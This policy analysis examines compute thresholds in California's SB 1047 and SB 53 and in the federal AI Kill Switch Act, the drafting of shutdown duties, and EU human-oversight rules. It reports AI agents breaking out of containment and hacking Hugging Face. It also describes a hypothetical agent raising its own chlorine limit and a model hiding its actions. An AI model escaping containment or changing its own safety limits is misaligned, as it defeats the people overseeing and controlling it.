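On these assumptions, the Kill Switch Act would start to apply at about 7 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below California's threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, and one that just reached the EU threshold would cost about $14 million.

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost test makes no difference, because any run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million. Below about $1.44, some runs above 10^26 operations cost too little to be covered. At $1, a developer could use up to 1.4 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 applied.

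SB 1047 used the price of cloud computing at the start of training, but the Kill Switch Act uses the "prevailing market price" and doesn't specify a date. If that means the current price, a model could fall outside the law just because renting chips had become cheaper.

### How thresholds drift

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

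More recent models seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

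At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year from now, or 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The required compute would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. SB 53 became law in September 2025, so by around the start of 2027 a developer could reach the capability that its threshold represented then while staying below the EU's threshold.

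This estimate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama generations, Ho and colleagues found annual improvements ranging from none to 50-fold, so the one-year figure could be between 10^26 and 2 × 10^24. When they tracked the models with the best training methods rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but didn't have enough data to test this.

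Dollar thresholds go out of date faster than compute thresholds, because hardware improves as well as algorithms, and the two gains multiply. If hardware had become 11 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019, the Moore's law rate that Hernandez and Brown use for comparison, the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of about 480.

Whether a legislature should raise or lower its threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to catch any model with a specific dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to catch only the most capable models of the day, it has to rise as companies spend more on training, or it will eventually cover many ordinary models. SB 53 has both aims. It applies to "frontier" models but is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, and a model can stay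 just as dangerous after newer ones overtake it.

### Claude models below California's threshold

The drift has already affected leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training.

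In SB 53's first year, then, some of the most capable models available fell below its compute threshold. Anthropic is probably still covered, because the law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, even one frontier model. Kaplan said only "most", so there may be exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, and in December 2025 it published a framework for complying with SB 53, so it evidently considered itself covered.

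A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its frontier models, and a public report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified one. Neither requirement applies to its other models. This was deliberate. The California Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

| Situation | Does SB 53 cover the company? | Does it cover the model? |
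|---|---|---|
| The company has trained one model above 10^26, and now releases a separate one that used 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| It trains the larger model further and releases the result | Yes | Yes, because the compute adds up |
| It distils the larger model into a smaller one that used 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear, but probably not |
| It has no model above 10^26, but has started a run that it intends to take past that point | Yes | Only the one in training |
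| It has no model above 10^26 and no such run under way | No, whatever its revenue | No |

In the first situation, a company can have the full set of duties for a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and none for a better model trained with 8 × 10^25. Anthropic can still choose to apply its framework to every Claude model. But if California used the same definition for a shutdown duty, a company would not have to be able to shut down the better model.

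The last situation is more worrying, because it could apply to a company that trains models efficiently enough that it never needs a very large run. Nesov's guesses suggest that this may happen soon. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the training methods available in 2026 could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26, which is California's threshold.

Any Claude model that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU rules. A run of 6 × 10^25 operations would cost $83 million at $2 a chip-hour, which is too little for the final run alone to bring the model under the Kill Switch Act. BackslashN argued that proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous models, which might not need such clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous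 capabilities take.

A law that covers a company may not apply to every serious incident involving its models. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which is separate from the law's thresholds for coverage.

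### Whether to keep compute thresholds

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department has to favour simple definitions that companies can apply before training a model and that outsiders can verify. It has an online form for public comments on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

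Compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, and comparing that figure with a threshold is easy. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that compute does less well on the third. Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on public estimates would not know which models the law covered. It would need figures from the companies and some way of checking them.

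A capability test measures a model's danger more directly than compute does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of some steps in a biological weapons attack, with and without access to a model. The testers then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. A model that raised it a lot would be a good candidate for regulation even if it had used little compute.

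But developers can run such a test only once they have a model, and someone has to decide how much of an increase is too much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a unit that would represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. On this view, a benchmark score is another proxy, and a threshold based on it could also stop matching the danger over time. Small companies might also have to pay for expensive tests just to find out whether the law applied to them.

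OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Unlike compute, it would reflect improvements in how companies carry out that stage. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pachocki also proposes that companies adopt the limits themselves, whereas a law would need a way to stop companies from choosing test texts that work in their favor.

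A revenue threshold is easy to check from a company's accounts and spares small firms heavy paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have SB 53's basic duties but would not have to publish a safety framework, and it would have no duties under the Kill Switch Act.

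The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, includes tests for compute and revenue. It also tests for a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI staff. A separate requirement concerns what the company's systems can do. The tests for capital and research spending would cover a well-funded company with no products to sell. The additional tests would also give companies and regulators more to dispute, such as which employees count as AI staff.

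Designation by a regulator can cover cases that a formula would miss, such as an efficient model just below the threshold. But companies may not know before training a model whether it will bring new duties, and the regulator has to find out that the model exists, gather evidence about it and defend its decision. The EU allows designation despite these drawbacks. California gave officials neither this power nor the lesser one of adjusting the definitions. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power when they narrowed the bill.

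That choice makes drift harder to correct, because the legislature has to pass a new law each time. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to have ways to replace the metric itself as well as change the number. But a bill with broader powers might not have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU AI Act and other approaches, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

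Compute still seems worth keeping as a first filter, because no other measure is available as early and with as little effort. But it is a bad way to decide which of a covered company's models are dangerous. Legislators could instead apply the duties to any of the company's models that perform about as well as its frontier models on agreed tests. That would cover the efficient Claude models without requiring small companies to test anything.

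It would not cover a company that never crosses the compute threshold. To cover such a company, a legislature would have to lower the threshold or let a regulator designate individual models. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover training runs costing about $14 million at the prices above, and that cost will keep falling. A revenue test could exempt smaller developers, but it would also exempt any that trained a dangerous model before earning much revenue.

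## Writing a duty to be able to shut a model down

The drafters of a shutdown duty have to decide what a covered company must stop, in which copies of the model and how quickly, what happens to services that depend on the model, and whether the company keeps or destroys the weights.

### What has to stop

A company can intervene at several points, with different effects.

- Stopping training prevents a developer from finishing a more capable model. It disturbs few customers, because they use finished models. It matters most if a model could become dangerous before its release.
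- Stopping inference halts a finished model for everyone. That includes the developer's own staff, and any agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) that is partway through a job.
- Ending user access locks customers out, but the model can keep running. An agent might go on with a task that its user started an hour earlier.
- Suspending one account deals with a single criminal or faulty product. If the fault is in the model itself, other customers can still run into it.
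- Disabling one capability, such as sending commands to machinery, keeps the rest of the service going. This is fairly easy if the model uses a separate piece of software for the purpose. It is much harder to remove knowledge that the model acquired in training.

California's SB 1047 used one term, "full shutdown", for stopping both training and the finished model. The version the Legislature passed required a developer to have this ability before it began training. The federal AI Kill Switch Act treats user access and individual accounts separately, but does not mention training. In any case, the bill would probably not cover a model that a company has not yet offered to customers.

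### Which copies have to stop

A developer may run many copies of a model on its own and rented computers, license some to other companies and publish the weights for anyone to download. The argument for covering every copy is that a dangerous model is dangerous wherever it runs. But a developer can only obey a duty that is limited to copies it can reach. Amendments over the summer of 2024 moved SB 1047 towards this narrower duty.

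| Version of SB 1047 | Meaning of "full shutdown" | Copies other people run |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Stopping the model and "all copies and derivative models" on computers that the original developer or a computing cluster operator holds or controls | Covered on a large cluster, unless the copy came with a standard public licence |
| June 20 | Stopping any of three things: training, "a covered model", or all derivatives that the developer controls | Derivatives not covered; "a covered model" unclear |
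| As passed in August | Stopping all of three things: training, a covered model that the developer controls, and all derivatives that it controls | Not covered |

The June 5 wording appears as struck-out text in the June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its reference to computing clusters, meaning very large groups of linked machines, could have included copies that the developer had nothing to do with, such as an open-weight model that someone had downloaded and run on a rented cluster. An exclusion for certain licences was apparently meant to prevent this. It covered licences that the licensor had neither granted at its own discretion nor negotiated separately, which roughly describes an open-source licence. The California Chamber of Commerce rightly complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

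The same version exempted derivative models from most duties, but it defined derivatives to include unmodified copies. The committee pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for covered models and their derivatives.

The June 20 definition created a new problem by requiring the ability to stop "any" of three things. A developer that could halt only its training runs might have argued that it complied. The final bill changed "any" to "all".

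The final bill still contained an apparent mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A developer that spent $1 million fine-tuning its own model could have argued that the result was not a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not apply. This was probably unintended, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. But it shows how much a shutdown clause depends on definitions elsewhere in a bill.

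### The open-weight objection

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, explained the main objection to the bill's early text in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The bill required developers to be able to halt a model and all its derivatives, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights. A developer that published a covered model's weights would therefore break the law, so the shutdown clause would effectively ban open-weight frontier models. The group acknowledged that nobody had yet openly released a model large enough to be covered, but thought open developers might soon do so.

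This argument is sound if the duty covers every copy, but not if it covers only the copies that the developer controls. In June, the Assembly committee tried to limit the duty to those copies. It also wanted to let developers build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself. According to the committee's analysis, the open-source community could "rest easy".

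In August, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still objected in Fortune (2024) that the bill would "shackle" open-source development by requiring a "kill switch" in all models above a certain threshold. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open-source models once they had left the original developer's control.

Brookings considers it unclear whether Li misrepresented the bill. In the June 20 text, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model", so the duty could have extended to a model the developer had already released. Legislators added the missing words in August. Brookings also thinks earlier versions clearly required developer control, but the June 5 text does not support this, because it also counted machines held by cluster operators.

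### What the amendment left out

The amendment made the duty possible to obey, but it left nobody responsible for shutting down some of the most worrying copies. Someone could download an open-weight frontier model, remove its safeguards and use it to plan an attack. Brookings reported in 2024 that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The final SB 1047 would not have required anyone to be able to shut down such a copy. The same was true of a stolen copy, because the thief would control it.

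SB 1047 relied on precautions before release instead. A developer had to protect the weights from theft, test what other people's modifications might do, and keep the model private if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer's last chance to stop an open-weight model is before publishing it, so a shutdown duty cannot correct a misjudgment of the risk after that.

Companies that rent out computing power could partly remedy this by stopping copies on their own machines. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 required operators of large clusters to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly in an emergency. The June version required them to be able to shut down any resources being used to train a covered model, which would not have helped with a finished model that someone had downloaded. Neither version could have stopped a copy on a criminal's own computers.

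The final bill did not define "controlled" either. A developer clearly controls a copy on its own servers, and presumably one on rented servers. But if it licenses a copy to a bank that runs the model on machines with no internet connection, the developer may have a contractual right to withdraw the model but no technical means of doing so. If control means technical ability, developers can escape the duty by selling products they cannot switch off. If it includes a contractual right, the duty covers the bank's copy, and the developer has to arrange for the bank to stop it on request. The second definition seems better for licensed copies, though it still leaves out weights that anyone can download.

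### The "kill switch" label

Some of the disagreement was about the term "kill switch", which suggests a device inside the model that everyone who downloads it would also receive. SB 1047 required no such device. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers could decide how to perform a shutdown.

In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described SB 1047 as requiring "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'". Opponents of the bill also used the term, and CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* applied it to the separate duty on cluster operators. Brookings used it while correcting misunderstandings of the bill. Representative Ted Lieu later put it in the title of his federal bill, although that bill's operative clauses refer only to "shutdown capability".

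### How fast a shutdown must be

SB 1047 as passed required the ability to shut a model down "promptly". Lieu's bill doesn't specify how quickly a company must be able to do this, but it requires a company that receives an order to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied.

A limit in minutes would be much easier to test, but legislators may reasonably hesitate to choose one because how quickly a shutdown can safely happen depends on what is being shut down. A developer can suspend a fraudster's account almost immediately, while factory staff may need an hour to take over from an AI system. A law could set a short limit for suspending an account and a longer one for a shutdown that affects essential services, but neither bill does.

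### What happens to dependent services

SB 1047 required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Montana legislators deleted a similar clause from their bill. Without such a clause, a developer might conclude that only speed matters under the law.

But a developer that first considers the problem during an emergency is too late to arrange a substitute, and may not even know which of its customers run essential services. Another provision of SB 1047 probably addressed this better. It required each developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and to publish a redacted version of that description. A hospital could have read it before deciding how much to rely on the model.

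### Whether to keep the weights

The early versions of SB 1047 let the state attorney general ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights in cases of harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes a later version, lists fines, injunctions and damages but does not mention deletion. Under Lieu's bill, a company that receives an order must instead preserve the weights and the telemetry, the records of how the system has been running.

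Deleting a copy of a model's weights prevents anyone from restarting or stealing that copy. It also destroys evidence, and it cannot be undone if the official who ordered it was wrong. For a covered model, it could destroy the product of more than $100 million worth of computation. Preserved weights let investigators try to reproduce the failure and the company restore the service after a successful appeal.

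Preservation is the better default for these reasons, but the company needs to keep the weights secure. Lieu's bill does not require the company to move them offline or to limit who can load them. If the model is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, a law should probably require both.

### The veto and the retreat to disclosure

The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have required companies to be able to turn off the models that they directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). But the main reasons given by Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, had little to do with shutdowns:

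- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so.
- It did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
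- It lacked a basis in an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The first objection has held up well, because Anthropic trained some of its leading 2026 models with less compute than SB 1047's threshold. The second is less persuasive as a criticism of a shutdown duty. A hosted model may write poems and help run a power plant from the same servers, so its developer needs to be able to stop it whatever most customers use it for. Where a model is used matters more for deciding when and how to shut it down than for deciding whether its developer must be able to.

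SB 53, the successor bill, had no shutdown clause in its draft of July 8, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed requiring developers only to state, when describing how they would respond to a critical incident, whether they could "promptly shut down copies" of the models they owned and controlled. The limit to models under a developer's control excluded open-weight models.

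A developer could have complied by answering no. That answer would still have been useful to customers and emergency planners. A developer that falsely answered yes would have risked a penalty, because the bill prohibited materially false statements about how companies manage catastrophic risk.

The law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), omits even this requirement. The corresponding item reads only "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents." According to the committee's September analysis, legislators had simplified the disclosure rules while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns, but its list of changes does not mention the shutdown statement. Within about a year, California had gone from a bill that required a shutdown capability to a draft that required developers to disclose whether they had one, and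 then to a law that requires neither.

A developer that discovers a critical incident posing an imminent risk of death must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law does not require the developer to stop the model unless the developer's own published framework promised to do so.

### The capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives returns to a required capability and is more specific than SB 1047. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

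1. Stop inference.
2. Terminate user access.
3. Suspend access for an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Shutting down could mean removing the model from the servers and preventing a restart. The bill also does not define "use pattern", but the term would let a company block one type of activity across many accounts, such as attempts to break into computer networks.

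The third capability covers any risk that a user will break the law or violate the company's terms of service, not only catastrophic risks. Companies already suspend accounts for such reasons, so the capability should not be difficult to build. The new requirement would be the ability to suspend users whom a government official had identified.

The bill also lists milder measures that a company could match to the severity and urgency of a risk:

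- slowing the model down, or limiting user access or computing power, which the bill calls throttling
- disabling or restricting one capability
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup, or to an earlier version of the model

The Secretary only has to "consider" requiring this graduated response, and must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This weakens the Secretary's emergency power to order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident. If the rule requires only the four basic capabilities, a company may be unable to disable one function or move a customer to a backup. The Secretary would then have to choose among suspending particular users, cutting everyone off and doing nothing.

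The deadlines create a similar problem. The binding rule is due within 90 days of enactment, but the voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown are not due until day 180. Companies could therefore be under the duty for three months before the government published those standards. If the duty is to apply by day 90, the department would have about 60 days to draft the rule, take public comments and revise it, because there is usually a 30-day wait before a federal rule takes effect.

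This order is defensible for the basic capabilities, because a company that hosts a model already knows how to stop serving it. Companies would most need the standards for moving a customer's operation safely to another system, which is much harder. The bill requires the Secretary to issue the rule again every year, so the Secretary could require the four basic capabilities first and add the graduated response after the standards are ready.

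### A hospital and a water utility

Suppose a hospital and a water utility use the same hosted model. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' records for emergency doctors. The utility uses it as an agent that checks the water every minute and adjusts the chlorine. One night the agent raises its own chlorine limit. Lieu's bill would count this as a loss of control, because the system has altered a safety restriction without authorisation. The developer does not yet know whether the fault is in the model or in the way the utility set it up.

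| Measure | Hospital | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Doctors lose the summaries and have to read the full records | The agent stops, but the chlorine pump may stay at its last setting |
| Suspend the utility's account | No change | Same as a full shutdown |
| Disable machine control for all customers | No change | The agent can advise staff, who set the pump themselves |
| Throttle the model to a tenth of its speed | Summaries may arrive too late to help | The agent checks the water every ten minutes |
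| Switch to a backup or an earlier version | An older model writes the summaries, perhaps less well | A conventional controller runs the pump |

A full shutdown interrupts the hospital's service and may not make the water safe. If the agent has already set the pump too high, the pump may stay at that setting after the agent stops. The utility has to put another controller in charge and correct the dose, whatever the developer does to the model.

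Throttling an agent could be more dangerous for a particular customer than stopping it, even though throttling appears to be the mildest measure. A slowed agent still controls the pump but takes longer to notice a mistake.

A better response would start with the utility switching to its conventional controller while the developer disabled machine control for everyone. The hospital could keep using the model for summaries. If the developer then found the model misbehaving elsewhere, it could move the hospital to an earlier version, provided it didn't have the same fault. If the problem continued, the developer could shut the model down completely.

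A graduated response takes time, however, and requires the developer to understand roughly what has gone wrong. If the model were breaking into other companies' networks or hiding what it was doing, the developer could not be confident that disabling one function would contain it. An immediate full shutdown might then be safer, even though it would disrupt the hospital.

Lieu's bill would require the developer to notify the hospital and the utility of a government order as soon as practicable, which could be after the model had stopped. It would not require either customer to prepare for a shutdown. The developer can keep an earlier version of the model ready for the hospital, but the utility can return to a conventional controller only if it has kept one that works.

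## Requiring human operators to oversee and stop a system

A shutdown capability only helps if somebody notices that a system has gone wrong and decides to use it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives that job to people who oversee the system while it is running. The article applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The general-purpose models covered by the EU code of practice are a separate category.

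Whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on how the company offering it describes its uses. Draft Commission guidance says that companies offering multi-purpose systems, such as platforms for AI agents, should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. Otherwise, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the high-risk duties will apply to them.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

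The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market its provider. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. Overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
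3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state"

The fifth item is a safety brake that includes the fail-safe state Brad Smith's 2023 proposal left out. But the article doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit. A recruiter can switch off a hiring tool and read the applications instead, but stopping a machine such as the water utility's chlorine pump may not make it safe. All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a minor tool needs fewer controls.

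*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for oversight failures, points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. The deployer's duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* partly fill this gap.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Builds in oversight measures where technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to take, or both | Assigns overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
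| During use | Has supplied the means to monitor the system and interpret its output | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Has supplied a way to intervene or stop | Suspends use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and tells the provider and the authorities |

Even if a provider supplies an excellent stop button, the deployer could assign it to someone too busy to watch the screen. The deployer is free to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no minimum number of overseers or hours of training. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume it is enough. Such a chart does not show whether the overseer can interpret the system's output or has ever overruled it.

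Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

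### Turning the article into something testable

An inspector cannot judge whether people oversee a system "effectively" without a more specific test. The EU usually solves this with a harmonised standard, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, translates legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to write one. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

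A provider that follows the standard then gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that a particular system breaks the law. The reasoning is that the EU has already judged the standard adequate, so each company should not have to argue the point again. As with the code of practice, a provider may instead demonstrate compliance in its own way.

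The draft standard on human oversight covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition published by Germany's standards body, DIN, includes sections on the time available to react, overloaded overseers and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It separates continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event, and has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. A section on testing for automation bias may be the most useful, since Article 14 only requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of that bias.

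CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft on logging, shows how specific such standards can be. A system must record events automatically throughout its life. The provider must analyse what could go wrong and, if the harm would be irreversible, keep the logs until someone can identify it. An inspector could check whether the provider's storage settings match its risk analysis.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 into questions for companies that use language models in hiring. They include:

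- In which situations should a recruiter disregard or reverse the system's output, and how does the system alert them?
- Can recruiters correct a misread CV or change a ranking outside those predefined situations?
- How does the system log an override?
- Do recruiters know how automation bias could affect applicants?

A company could answer all of these questions well and still employ recruiters who accept every ranking. Finding out whether oversight works would take a separate test, because the questions only cover whether it is possible.

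### Late standards and new dates

The standards are more than a year late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure that October, aiming to finish the delayed drafts by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that members can skip the formal vote on a draft that does well in its public enquiry. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first edition could contain a flaw that someone had already reported, and companies that follow that edition could gain a presumption of conformity.

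By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards, on quality management. DIN says the human oversight draft was open for comments until October 7. The catalogue entry for CEN's logging draft gives a publication date of May 30, 2027.

Outsiders have trouble following this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the human oversight draft. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness from the bodies writing the standards.

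The delay was one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk duties themselves, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of those duties would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027, for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools
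- August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in regulated products

The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies can now plan around a known date, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. If the human oversight standard came out at the same time as the logging standard, providers of Annex III systems would have about six months to apply it.

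Until then, a company has several texts to work from, but none of them gives it a presumption of conformity on human oversight:

- Article 14 itself, whose wording a company can already design for.
- National guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published practical recommendations on human oversight to use until the standards are ready, and plans to update them in line with the Omnibus.
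- Drafts. Besides the European one, there is an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems (Data Protection Report, 2026). A deployer could use these measures to prepare its future overseers.

Under the transition rules, a system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This creates an incentive to leave systems unchanged. A provider might release a hiring tool in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements, including to its oversight features. This is a prediction, since the date has not arrived.

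### Whether overseers improve the results

Article 14 assumes that a person who can overrule a system will make its results better. That depends on how many errors the person catches and how many correct outputs they spoil. Oversight reduces the total number of errors only if:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly overruled

Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and the overseer catches half of its errors. The overseer then reduces the total number of errors only by overruling fewer than about 5.6% of the correct outputs. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.5%, so an overseer who was useful with the old system could easily make the new one less accurate. This calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and preventing one disaster may be worth many unnecessary stops.

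Automation bias reduces the share of errors that people catch. They may fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation.

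*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance and ten texts about risk-assessment tools used in US criminal justice and child welfare. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid that restriction by having an employee approve each decision. Others stressed that staff could use their discretion. Seven, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" oversight or warned against superficial oversight, but none defined "meaningful" precisely.

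Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. London police checking a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output are a popular remedy, but they sometimes made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

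Green reviewed existing studies and did not combine their results into a single estimate. Most of the studies were about tools that give a score or a prediction about one person. They are good evidence about hiring and credit systems, but weaker evidence about whether an operator would stop an AI agent that was damaging a computer network.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have since run a large experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. They used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" one had no access to either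 characteristic.

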